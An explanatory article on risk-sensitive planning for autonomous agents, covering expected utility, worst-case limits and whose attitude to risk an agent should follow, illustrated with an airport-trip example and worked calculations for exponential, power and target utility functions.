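# Planning under non-linear utility with worst-case guarantees for autonomous agents

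## The planning problem, utility and the worst case

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a journey-planning program, usually has to act before it knows how its actions will turn out. The standard approach scores each possible course of events and picks the plan with the best average score. Planning under non-linear utility with worst-case guarantees differs in two ways. The planner averages a function of the final score instead of the score itself, so a bad result can count for more than its size alone would suggest. It also rejects any plan whose final score could, according to the planner's model, be at or below a stated limit. *Probabilistic Planning with Non-Linear Utility Functions and Worst-Case Guarantees* (Ermon, Gomes and colleagues, 2012) sets out this combined problem in general form.

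### A trip to the airport

Suppose an agent is driving a traveller to the airport. The first leg takes 20 or 40 minutes, with equal probability, and ends at a junction. There the agent chooses between the motorway and local roads. The motorway takes 20 minutes with probability 0.9 and 60 minutes with probability 0.1, regardless of how long the first leg took. Local roads always take 30 minutes.

The usual model for a problem like this is a Markov decision process (MDP). Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, date the first formulations to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. An MDP has four parts:

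(S, A, P, r)

S is the set of states, which are the traveller's home, the junction and the airport in this example. A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and r is the reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The legs of the trip take random amounts of time, but Ermon and colleagues point out that a road network with random travel times is still a finite MDP if each travel time has finitely many possible values.

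The total reward w is the sum of the step rewards in one run of n steps:

w = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

Costs count as negative rewards, so a trip of 70 minutes has a total reward of −70. A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action to take in every situation the agent can reach. Each policy produces its own probabilities P(w | π) for the possible total rewards, and the expected value is the average of those totals, weighted by probability:

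E[w | π] = Σ P(w | π) · w

Two more definitions concern what can happen at all, however rarely. The support of a probability distribution, as Gaba and Guha (2025), in *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, define it, is the set of outcomes with positive probability. The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest total reward in its support:

supp(π) = { w : P(w | π) > 0 }  and  d(π) = min supp(π)

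The two simplest policies for the airport trip always make the same choice at the junction, regardless of what happened on the first leg. They compare as follows, in minutes.

| Policy | Possible trip times, with probabilities | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the motorway | 40 (0.45), 60 (0.45), 80 (0.05), 100 (0.05) | 54 | 100 |
| Always local roads | 50 (0.5), 70 (0.5) | 60 | 70 |

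A policy can also make the choice depend on how long the first leg took. The agent could take the motorway after a quick first leg and local roads after a slow one, or do the reverse. Including the two policies that always choose the same route, there are four deterministic policies.

### What the average hides

The always-motorway policy takes 54 minutes on average, but a single trip takes 40, 60, 80 or 100 minutes, and one trip in twenty takes 100. If the traveller's flight closes after 90 minutes, they will miss it one time in twenty. Comparing only average times misses this risk and makes the motorway look six minutes better.

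The classic defence of averages is that, by the law of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times, independently, will very probably get an average result close to the expected value. But many decisions aren't repeated often enough for this to apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. People choose a career or a spouse a handful of times at most. Even when a choice recurs, the trials may not be independent. For example, a failed course of antibiotics makes it more likely that the next will fail too.

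Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos every day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company has good reason to track its average power consumption and delay, but the patient will experience only one outcome, not the average. Koenig, Muise and Sanner, in *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, argue that high-stakes decisions made once are typical of several uses of AI planning, and give oil spills and spacecraft as examples.

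The average can be a poor criterion even when a decision is repeated many times. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, describe a commuter who can cycle to work in 45 minutes or drive in 33 minutes on average, but 71 in heavy traffic. The commuter makes this journey every working day, yet the employer may still object if the 71-minute mornings happen too often, because the quick mornings don't make up for them.

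### Utility and attitudes to risk

A utility function U assigns a value to each total reward. It never decreases, so a better total is never worth less. The expected utility of a policy is the probability-weighted average of these values:

E[U(w) | π] = Σ P(w | π) · U(w)

The planner applies U to the whole outcome of each run and only then takes the average. If it averaged first, U would do no work in a problem with a single score, because any increasing function of the average ranks the policies exactly as the average does. (In the problems that Mertens and colleagues study, with several scores at once, averaging first is a real alternative, and it suits decisions that recur often.)

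The planner also cannot apply U to each step and add up the results, because Koenig and colleagues note that this is in general a different objective. On the airport trip, an hour in a motorway jam would then reduce utility by the same amount whether the first leg was quick or slow. But the whole trip takes 80 minutes after a quick first leg and 100 after a slow one, and the traveller may catch the flight only if it takes 80.

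The curvature of U represents the planner's attitude to risk. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz compare a certain payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1,000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both pay 50 on average, so a planner with the linear utility function U(w) = w is indifferent between them, or risk-neutral. Under a concave function, each further unit of w adds less utility than the one before. With U(w) = √w, the lottery has an expected utility of about 1.6 and the certain payment a utility of about 7.1, so the planner is risk-averse and takes the certain payment. Under a convex function, each further unit adds more utility than the one before. With U(w) = w², the lottery has an expected utility of 50,000 and the certain payment a utility of 2,500, so the planner is risk-seeking and takes the lottery.

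Numbers such as 1.6 and 50,000 mean nothing except in comparison with other utilities from the same function. The certainty equivalent translates them back into the original units. It is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the gamble:

CE = U⁻¹( E[U(w)] )

For the lottery above, the certainty equivalent is 2.5 under the square-root function, 50 under the linear function and about 224 under the square function. So the risk-averse planner would sell its ticket for anything over 2.5, although the ticket pays 50 on average.

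Liu and Koenig (2005), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, give an example with larger stakes, a choice between an even chance of $10 million or nothing and a certain $4.5 million. The gamble is worth $5 million on average, so a planner that maximises the average takes it, though many people would not. Under the concave utility function U(w) = −0.9999997^w, the gamble has an expected utility of −0.525 and the certain sum a utility of −0.260, so the certain sum is preferred. The gamble's certainty equivalent under this function is about $2.15 million. Someone with that attitude to risk who delegated the choice to an average-maximising planner would have a 50% chance of getting nothing.

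All the totals on the airport trip are negative, so a concave utility function means that each extra minute of travel hurts more than the last. A linear function is also valid, and fits someone who minds every minute equally.

Using utilities does not strengthen the long-run argument for averaging when a choice is made only once. The case for maximising expected utility in such choices rests instead on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to preferences between lotteries that satisfy a few axioms. The preferences must rank any two lotteries and must not form cycles. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C must be exactly as good as B. Anyone whose preferences satisfy these axioms chooses as though maximising the expected value of some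 utility function, which is unique up to a change of zero point and unit.

The theorem leaves the shape of the utility function open, so a cautious person and a gambler can both satisfy the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it controversial that reason requires the axioms, whichever set one picks, because some preferences that seem perfectly reasonable violate them.

### Adding a limit on the worst case

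A concave utility function gives bad outcomes more weight, but it does not rule them out. If the motorway jam is unlikely enough, the motorway has the higher expected utility, however sharply U falls for long trips, as long as its values are finite. The planner then chooses the motorway even though the trip could still take 100 minutes.

By contrast, the worst-case value depends only on which courses of events have non-zero probability, as Coraluppi and Marcus (1998) observe in *Risk-Sensitive, Minimax, and Mixed Risk-Neutral/Minimax Control of Markov Decision Processes*. If the chance of a jam falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the average for the always-motorway policy drops from 54 minutes to about 50, but its worst case stays at 100. A planner that minimises only the worst-case time will always choose local roads, even if the motorway jams once in a century.

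Ermon and colleagues combine the two criteria by giving them different jobs. The worst case decides which policies are admissible, and expected utility chooses among those:

maximise E[U(w) | π] over all policies π for which w > L in every possible outcome

L is the worst-case limit, and a policy that meets it is feasible. "Possible" here means possible according to the model, so the condition is the same as d(π) > L. If U is linear, the planner looks for the feasible policy with the best average total. If U is 1 when the total reaches some target and 0 otherwise, the planner looks for the feasible policy most likely to reach the target. Ermon and colleagues give their own airport example of this second case, in which a traveller wants the best chance of arriving three hours before departure but must never arrive after check-in closes.

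The problem has a solution only if L is below the best worst-case value that any policy can achieve. On the airport trip that value is −70. The first leg may be slow whatever the agent does, and if it is, the trip takes 70 minutes in total by local roads and could take 100 by motorway. Because the inequality is strict, no policy is feasible when L = −70, but one is when L = −71.

The formula joins two lines of work that had developed largely apart. Expected-utility planning dates back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738, by way of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Ronald Howard and James Matheson brought it to MDPs in 1972 with an exponential utility function, and Liu and Koenig later worked with much more general functions. *Categorizer Automata for Discounted-Sum Payoffs* (2026) is a recent contribution that covers rewards that count for less the later they arrive. Worst-case planning treats chance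 as an opponent and picks the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Heger (1994) applied this criterion to agents that learn by trial and error, with an algorithm that minimises the worst-case total cost. Critics usually find the criterion too cautious, and Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call it "typically too restrictive".

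Before Ermon and colleagues, Coraluppi and Marcus had already minimised expected cost subject to a bound on the worst-case cost, which is the combined problem with a linear utility function. They also showed that making a planner more risk-averse is not a reliable substitute for the bound. In their example, one action costs 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another costs 1.01 with probability 0.98 and otherwise 0.01 or 2.01. The second action has a higher average cost (1.01 against 1) and a higher worst-case cost (2.01 against 2), yet a mildly risk-averse planner with an exponential utility function prefers it because its cost hardly varies. This preference is coherent, but it means that increasing risk aversion does not move a planner steadily from a good average towards a good worst case, so someone who needs a firm limit has to state it separately.

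Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of hardware and software, study a closely related problem called beyond worst-case synthesis. Randour and colleagues look for a policy that guarantees a minimum level of performance however the environment behaves, and that also performs well on average under a probabilistic model of that environment. For the commuter, this could mean always reaching work within an hour while keeping the average journey short. Their objective is again an average of the raw total, whereas Ermon and colleagues allow any utility function that never decreases.

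## Deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should follow

A planner that maximises expected utility needs a utility function, and somebody has to choose its shape. People who plan for themselves can use their own, but when an agent plans for someone else, the shape cannot be worked out from that person's goals and the probabilities alone.

Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, illustrate this with two diners, Nate and Kate. Both value dinner at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and both put their chance of getting in at about 50%. The mediocre one is certain to have a table. Nate tries the new restaurant, and Kate books the mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their values and probabilities could not tell which diner would make which choice.

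Suppose that for both Nate and Kate, the new restaurant is worth 22, the mediocre one is worth 10 and a failed evening is worth nothing. Trying the new restaurant is a gamble worth 11 on average. Nate has the linear utility function U(w) = w, so he prefers the gamble to the 10 he would get from the mediocre restaurant. Kate has U(w) = √w, which gives her an expected utility of about 2.3 from the gamble and 3.2 from the mediocre restaurant, so she books a table at the mediocre one.

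Kate's choice may be reasonable even though she gives up value on average. Johanna Thoma's *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) supports this with a medical example. One treatment shortens a patient's life by two years for certain. Another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on its length, so the average loss is 1.8 years. Even a patient who values every year equally could reasonably choose the first treatment to avoid the chance of losing 18 years. Many people have preferences like this. In lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, which Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and 13–29% were risk-neutral, depending on the condition.

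If several attitudes to risk are reasonable, someone choosing for the patient has to settle on one. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* distinguishes three views. Under the permissive view, the chooser may apply any reasonable attitude, including their own. Under the deferential view, the chooser should follow the patient's attitude. Under the required view, anyone choosing for others must apply one particular attitude, whatever the patient's is.

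### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent can relate to its user. A proxy agent represents the user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to get good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or restricts it to a narrow range. An assistant that sends emails and arranges meetings in someone's name is a natural proxy, because other people will take its choices for the user's own. Lawyers have a similar role, but doctors and travel agents generally do not.

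How much a mismatch in attitudes to risk matters depends on why people have those attitudes. Suppose a cautious saver learns that an adviser staked their whole retirement fund on a bet and won. If the saver is cautious only as a strategy for ending up with enough money, they have lost nothing. But if they also object to the risk itself, the bet was bad for them even though it paid off. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* concludes that the usual reasons for respecting people's goals plausibly apply to an objection to risk itself, but are much weaker when caution is only a strategy. A cautious person might even be glad to have a more daring representative.

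Investment also shows why someone might prefer a tool. A saver who always makes the safe choice will very probably end up with less than one who accepts some risk, so an agent that copied the saver's caution in each decision could defeat the saver's long-term aims. Retirement plans usually deal with this by offering a small menu of portfolios. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce one from the brokerage Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 into about $390,000, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have produced about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. Experts chose the options, and none is all stocks or all bonds.

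A menu for the airport trip could offer a fast car that always takes the motorway and a steady car that always takes local roads. The developer could show travellers the average and longest trip times for each. These figures are easier to produce for a tool that behaves the same way for everyone than for a proxy fitted to one person. Fitting a proxy also requires a reliable measurement of the user's attitude to risk, and the existing methods often give conflicting results.

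Developers have several options between a pure proxy and a fixed tool. For example, they can have the agent copy the user's attitude to risk unless it is unreasonable, or start from a default attitude and move only part of the way towards the user's. They could also let the attitude vary with the stakes, so that the agent takes fewer chances with savings than with restaurant bookings.

### One rescue or a hundred

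Both models consider one user at a time, but a developer sets the behaviour of many agents at once. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this changes which attitude to risk looks reasonable. Thoma starts from the premise that today's artificial agents are not morally responsible for what they do, so they act as proxies for people who are. Those people could be what Thoma calls low-level agents, meaning individual users or the people whose decisions the machines take over, or high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control many decisions together. Thoma calls the choice between these two groups the moral proxy problem.

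In Thoma's main example, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will save one person for certain. At the second, it will save three people with probability 0.5 and nobody otherwise. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, so a centre that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always choose it. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the first, even with time to reflect, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral.

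Now suppose a designer has to fix one rule for 100 such cases, and the outcomes are independent of one another. The safe rule saves 100 people. The risky rule saves 3X people, where X is the number of successful rescues, and 150 on average. It does worse than the safe rule only if X is 33 or less:

P(X ≤ 33) = Σ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004, summing over k = 0 to 33

C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of 100. The risky rule therefore has about a 0.04% chance of doing worse, well below Thoma's upper bound of 0.5%. The chance is 50% in a single case and about 17% over ten cases. A designer who faces the choice a hundred times therefore has almost no reason to fear the risky option, unlike a coordinator who faces it once.

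Thoma's other example is a self-driving car that has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car if it changes lanes. Someone who especially wants to avoid killing two people might stay in the lane. But over 100,000 independent cases, staying kills 300 people on average, while changing lanes kills 200 on average and has only about a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

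An agent that stands in for a user should therefore sometimes be risk-averse, while one that stands in for a designer should be risk-neutral in each case. The cases are independent, so imposing the designer's rule does not change the odds in any single case and gives a cautious user no new reason to accept it. This differs from a traffic problem in which everyone gains if all cars follow a common rule. Designers and users also cannot simply share the decision, because they must first agree whether they are deciding about one case or a hundred.

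Thoma finds drawbacks to both options. Letting users decide respects reasonable disagreement and takes into account that users are closest to the harm and may feel responsible for it, but it almost certainly leads to more deaths overall. Letting designers decide avoids those extra deaths, and designers do face the combined choice. But it also gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and users have to live with outcomes they would not have risked.

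The case for the designer's rule is stronger the better the risky option is. Thoma also considers a version in which the second accident offers only a 34% chance of saving three. Over 100 cases, the risky rule then saves 102 people on average, against 100 for the safe rule, and has about a 46% chance of doing worse. Reducing that chance to 0.04% would take more than 50,000 independent cases. Few rescue services will ever face so many, so a designer choosing between such close options is in much the same position as a single coordinator.

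### When agents share an error

Thoma explicitly assumes that the rescues are independent, and the argument depends on this. If all 100 rescues instead depended on the same coin flip, the risky rule would save either 300 people or nobody, with equal probability. It would still save 150 on average, but repetition would not make the result any safer, because the risky rule would do worse than the safe rule half the time, exactly as in a single case.

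Real cases will mostly fall between these extremes. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always turn out alike. The standard deviation of the average number of lives saved per case, over n cases, is:

1.5 × √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/n )

The risky rule saves 1.5 lives per case on average, 0.5 more than the safe rule. Over 100 independent cases, the standard deviation of this average is 0.15, so the safe rule does better only if the risky rule falls more than three standard deviations short of its expected result. If the correlation between cases is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 0.5, and the safe rule does better after a shortfall of about one standard deviation. Adding more cases barely helps, because the standard deviation never falls below 0.47.

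Artificial agents are likely to be somewhat correlated. Copies of one program will tend to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, whereas human coordinators make different mistakes. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that automated systems are often fast, numerous and correlated, and cite the sudden crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading. They also expect a few companies and models to dominate at first, so agents built on a handful of designs would make decisions that millions of people used to make separately.

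A shared error in the probabilities is worse than correlated luck. If every agent puts the chance of a successful rescue at 0.5 when it is really 0.3, the risky rule saves only 90 people per 100 cases on average. As the number of cases grows, it becomes more certain that the risky rule will save fewer people than the safe one. So besides a large number of cases, a designer who relies on Thoma's argument needs evidence that the agents' errors are largely independent and that their estimates are right on average.

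### A promise to each person

Aggregation also affects a total differently from a promise to each individual. Suppose a company's cars make 100 independent airport trips, each with one traveller whose flight closes after 90 minutes. If the cars always take the motorway, they save an average of 600 minutes in total compared with local roads. The chance that the motorway takes longer in total is about four in a million. For a company that cares about total driving time, this is an even stronger case than the hundred rescues.

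Yet each traveller still has a 5% chance of a 100-minute trip, and the chance that at least one of the hundred misses a flight is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. If the company has promised every traveller that they will catch their flight, it will almost certainly break that promise to someone, and the minutes that other travellers save do not compensate that person. The company can keep its promise to all of them by using local roads.

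The rescue case is different because the risky rule can be defended to each person separately. Suppose the two accidents have N victims in total, and a person knows they will be one of the victims but not which one. The safe rule gives them a 1/N chance of rescue and the risky rule a 1.5/N chance. If they care only about surviving, they will prefer the better chance however risk-averse they are, because only two outcomes are possible. In Thoma's example, the coordinator is cautious about the number of people saved, and the victims have no obvious reason to share that caution. The travellers do have a reason to be cautious, because each of them takes both long and short trips and may reasonably give up six minutes on average to avoid the long ones.

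Suppose two savers would each rather have $100 for certain than an even chance of $210 or nothing. A planner could toss one coin and give $210 to the winner and nothing to the loser, so the total would be $210 instead of the $200 from giving each saver $100. If a larger total counts as better, the planner's gamble is certain to turn out better, yet both savers would refuse it. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* reports work by Simon Blessenohl and others showing that this problem is general, and that a planner who defers to everyone's attitude to risk may have to reject options that are certain to turn out better overall.

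Repeating a gamble many times does not improve its worst case either. Over 100 rescues, the worst case under the risky rule is that nobody survives, which has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, while the worst case under the safe rule is 100 survivors. Thoma's argument therefore supports a linear utility function for a designer who controls many independent cases, but it does not support dropping a limit that someone has promised to an individual.

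### When the person's attitude is unknown

A car that picks up a stranger may have no information about the stranger's attitude to risk. Thoma describes applying the most risk-averse of the reasonable attitudes in such cases as an attractive principle. It comes from the philosopher Lara Buchak, who would depart from it once the person's real attitude is known. Buchak gives the example of a carpool driver who finds the rear seatbelts broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but doesn't need it to repair the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to go.

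The word "reasonable" rules out the extreme caution of a planner that looks only at the worst case. On the airport trip, the principle probably still favours local roads, which take six minutes longer on average. In the hundred rescues, following it saves 50 fewer lives on average.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the principle counts losses but not missed gains. A client whose adviser is too cautious is less likely to lose money but also less likely to make it, and can fairly complain about the lost opportunity. Treating exposure to a loss as worse than the denial of an opportunity is already risk-averse, so the principle partly assumes what it is supposed to justify. The objection seems right for ordinary investments, where the possible loss and the missed gain are both money. It has less force for the seatbelts, because an injury is far worse than a delay.

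Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, goes further, arguing that choosing a riskier option for someone else is sometimes permissible even if it is worse on average. The case is easiest to make when all the options are bad. If the safe option is certain to leave a person in a desperate position, a gamble may be their only chance of a decent life. Buchak (2026) argues that taking a risk for one person closely resembles distributing benefits and burdens among several, and that the same scheme therefore applies whether or not the person's attitude to risk is known. The details of the scheme can be filled in differently, so it does not by itself settle how cautious a default should be.

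### How people choose for others

There is only weak evidence that people are consistently more careful with others than with themselves, so a cautious default may not match ordinary practice. An early review by Pavel Atanasov, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021), combined 18 studies with 4,784 participants. Choices for others were more risk-averse by 0.15 standard deviations, a small difference. The difference was 0.33 where losses were possible and was not significant where people could only gain.

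A larger review by Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, covered 49 studies and 7,576 participants. It found no overall difference between the risks people took for themselves and for others, but people took fewer risks for others in medical decisions, by about 0.27 standard deviations, and more in decisions about relationships, by about 0.55. The relationship studies all used or adapted one set of scenarios, so the larger figure may not hold more widely. Choices about money showed no overall difference, but nearly all of them involved small amounts.

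Polman and Wu's *Decision making for others involving risk* (2020) also found a very small overall difference of 0.10 standard deviations. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, their review showed that what people choose for others has little to do with what they predict those others would choose. So in practice, people don't follow a strong rule of deference.

Most of these studies used students and other laypeople, who seldom make decisions for clients. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) tested 1,337 working people in Norway in four experiments. The participants included financial advisers choosing a pension investment for themselves or for a client, and managers in local government and a hospital facing job cuts. None of the experiments found a difference in the main measure of risk preference between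 choosing for oneself and choosing for someone else. All four found that people took more risks when the same outcomes were presented as losses instead of gains.

This last result is awkward for a proxy agent, because if wording can change a professional's choices when the outcomes stay the same, an agent trained to copy those choices may learn the effect of the wording along with the attitude to risk. Even a consistent tendency in how people choose for others would not show how they should choose.

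### The duties of advisers and developers

The rules for human advisers give a more useful precedent, although they vary by profession. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that a financial adviser can't stop a client from putting all their savings into cryptocurrency, but has no obligation to help. Doctors need not order every test that an anxious patient wants or perform every operation that a bold one requests. In these examples, the client's attitude to risk counts but the professional can refuse to act on an extreme one, so they fit neither pure deference nor a single required attitude.

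According to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*, the philosopher Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as the outcomes patients prefer. In finance, US law relies partly on disclosure. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 and later rules require operators of workplace retirement plans to show returns over one, five and ten years beside a market benchmark, in a form that lets savers compare the options.

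Clatterbuck and colleagues derive similar duties for developers from the duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Developers would be negligent if they never tested how an agent behaves under different attitudes to risk, and reckless if they knew of an unreasonable risk and released the agent anyway. A few users might want an investment agent that put everything into lottery tickets, but a responsible developer would probably not offer it.

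Asking the user to approve each plan does not remove the developer's responsibility. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Its system detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact but warned the human supervisor only 0.2 seconds before. Prosecutors charged the supervisor, not the company. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that approval counts only if the user has enough time and information to give it.

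The planning problem offers a practical way to divide these responsibilities, because different people can choose the utility function U and the worst-case limit L. A developer can set L as a safeguard and let the user choose U, so that a bold user can take chances only among feasible policies. For the airport trip, the traveller could instead set L = −90 because of the flight, while the company uses a linear U because it wants short trips on average. The company then has to give up the always-motorway policy, even though that policy has the best average.

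A limit of this kind protects only what the reward measures. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a user who is very averse to being late and whose self-driving car therefore exceeds the speed limit by 30 miles per hour. This lowers the user's risk of being late but endangers everyone else on the road. If the car's reward measures only minutes, neither a more risk-averse U nor a stricter L will slow it down.

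## Turning an attitude to risk into a utility function

After deciding whose attitude to risk the agent should follow, the designer has to express that attitude as a utility function U for the planner. Most applications use one of a few standard forms, and the choice can change what the agent does. In the airport trip, each of the four deterministic policies is best under at least one of the forms below.

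### Measuring risk aversion

The words "concave" and "convex" describe which way a utility function bends, but not how strongly. The usual measure of strength carries the names of the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

A(w) = −U″(w) / U′(w)

U′ is the slope of the utility function, or the value of one more unit of reward, and U″ is the rate at which that slope changes. A is zero for a risk-neutral planner, positive for a risk-averse one and negative for a risk-seeking one. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility, which makes A comparable between planners. For a small gamble with variance σ², the certainty equivalent is about ½A(w)σ² below the average.

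How A changes with w matters as much as its size. If A is constant, past gains and losses don't affect the agent's choice about the next gamble. If A falls as w rises, the agent takes more chances when it is ahead, and if A rises with w, it takes more chances when it is behind.

### Exponential utility

The exponential form has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because A equals λ at every w:

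U(w) = −exp(−λw), with λ > 0

A trip of m minutes has a total reward of −m, so the planner minimises the average of the disutility exp(λm). At λ = 0.05, every 14 extra minutes roughly double the disutility.

Suppose the first leg has taken x minutes. At the junction, the expected disutilities are:

motorway: exp(λx) × (0.9 exp(20λ) + 0.1 exp(60λ))

local roads: exp(λx) × exp(30λ)

The factor exp(λx) appears in both and cancels, so the agent's choice depends on λ but not on whether the first leg was fast or slow. At λ = 0.050, the motorway is as bad as a certain 29.9 minutes, slightly better than the 30 minutes by local roads. At λ = 0.051, it is as bad as a certain 30.04 minutes, so the planner switches to local roads. The Arrow–Pratt approximation puts the switch at λ = 0.083, which is much too high, because it uses only the variance and ignores how skewed the motorway's travel times are.

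Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, trace the cancellation to what earlier work named the delta property: adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly that amount. Only linear and exponential functions have this property. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, proved a matching result about dynamic programming, the standard method of solving an MDP backwards from its last step. With a fixed number of steps, the only objectives it can optimise exactly from the ordinary states are the average and exponential utility. For the trip, the backward calculation is:

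C(s) = min over a of (1/λ) ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(λ[c + C(s′)])

Here c is the time the step takes, and C(s) is the fixed travel time that would be as bad as the rest of the trip from s. At λ = 0.05, C is 29.9 minutes at the junction and 62.3 minutes at home. So the always-motorway policy, which averages 54 minutes, is as bad as a trip that always takes about 62 minutes.

The property no longer holds under discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. If the second leg counts for 90% of its length, the planner treats that leg as though λ were 10% smaller. With λ = 0.055, it would accept a gamble on the second leg that it would refuse on the first. Liu and Koenig note that with discounting, every optimal policy for an exponential utility function may have to change over time.

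This form is easy to misuse in several ways. A designer who changes the unit of reward without changing λ changes the agent's attitude to risk, because λ = 0.05 per minute expresses the same attitude as λ = 3 per hour. A designer can also get the sign wrong. Ermon and colleagues tested exp(0.02w), which is convex and therefore risk-seeking, on a real road network with simulated travel times. The resulting policy was four times as likely as the average-maximising one to finish in under 2,900 units of time. This may suit someone who hopes for a very quick trip, but not a designer who wanted caution.

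A large λ can also give all plans an expected utility of minus infinity. In an example from Liu and Koenig, an agent repeats an action until it succeeds, with a 50% chance each time, and each attempt costs 1. Under U(w) = −(½)^w, each further attempt doubles the disutility and halves the probability of getting that far, so the expected utility is minus infinity. Another action has the same chance of success but costs 2 per attempt. It is worse, but its expected utility is also minus infinity, so the planner cannot rank the first action above it.

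Even a correctly specified λ is hard to interpret. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) eases this problem by showing that the best policy changes only at a finite number of breakpoints in λ, and it gives an algorithm that finds all the best policies. For the airport trip, the only breakpoint is at about 0.0507, so a designer can ask whether the traveller's λ is above or below it instead of trying to measure λ exactly.

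### Power utility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, list three common risk-averse forms: exponential, quadratic and isoelastic, which is the economist's name for power utility:

U(c) = (c^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α), or ln c when α = 1

For this form, A is α/c, so a richer planner accepts gambles of a given size more readily. With the quadratic form, U(c) = c − αc², A rises with wealth, which is less plausible. Utility also falls once c passes 1/(2α), so beyond that point the planner would prefer less wealth to more.

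Logarithmic utility resolves the St. Petersburg paradox. In this lottery, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three and so on. The average prize is infinite, yet most people would pay only around ten dollars to play. According to Koenig and Simmons, someone with logarithmic utility would pay up to $7.79 if they owned $100, and up to $10.95 if they owned $1,000.

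Power utility requires positive amounts, so for costs the designer has to decide what to measure, and this choice can reverse the agent's behaviour. If the planner minimises the kth power of the minutes used, m, its absolute risk aversion A is (k − 1)/m. This falls as the trip gets longer, so delay makes the agent more willing to take risks. With minutes cubed, the motorway is best after either first leg. With the fourth power, the agent takes local roads after a quick first leg and the motorway after a slow one. With the fifth power, it always takes local roads.

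Suppose instead that the traveller has 110 minutes available and the planner applies the power form with α = 2 to the minutes left. This makes A rise as time runs out, so the agent takes the motorway after a quick first leg and local roads after a slow one, the reverse of the fourth-power policy. Both functions are risk-averse, so a designer who specifies only "risk-averse" has not determined what the agent should do when it is late.

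### Targets and soft deadlines

A target utility function is 1 if the total reward reaches a target K and 0 otherwise. It is the easiest form to explain to a user, because the planner maximises the probability of reaching the target. Suppose the traveller wants to arrive within 60 minutes, so K = −60. The motorway succeeds with probability 0.9 whether the first leg was quick or slow. Local roads are certain to succeed after a quick first leg, with a total of 50 minutes, and certain to fail after a slow one, with a total of 70 minutes.

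The best policy therefore takes local roads after 20 minutes and the motorway after 40. It succeeds with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, compared with 0.90 for always taking the motorway and 0.50 for always taking local roads. An agent that didn't remember how long the first leg took could succeed with probability at most 0.90.

*Approximately Optimal Risk-Averse Routing Policies via Adaptive Discretization* (Hoy and Nikolova, 2015) shows that memory can be worth much more than this. In its example, a traveller has six units of time and passes up to three road segments, each of which takes no time with probability 1/2 and otherwise takes 1, 2 or 4 units. As soon as one segment takes no time, the traveller can turn off onto a direct road and arrive exactly on time. This policy succeeds with probability 7/8, while any route fixed in advance succeeds with probability 1/2. In larger versions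 of the network, the two probabilities approach 1 and 0.

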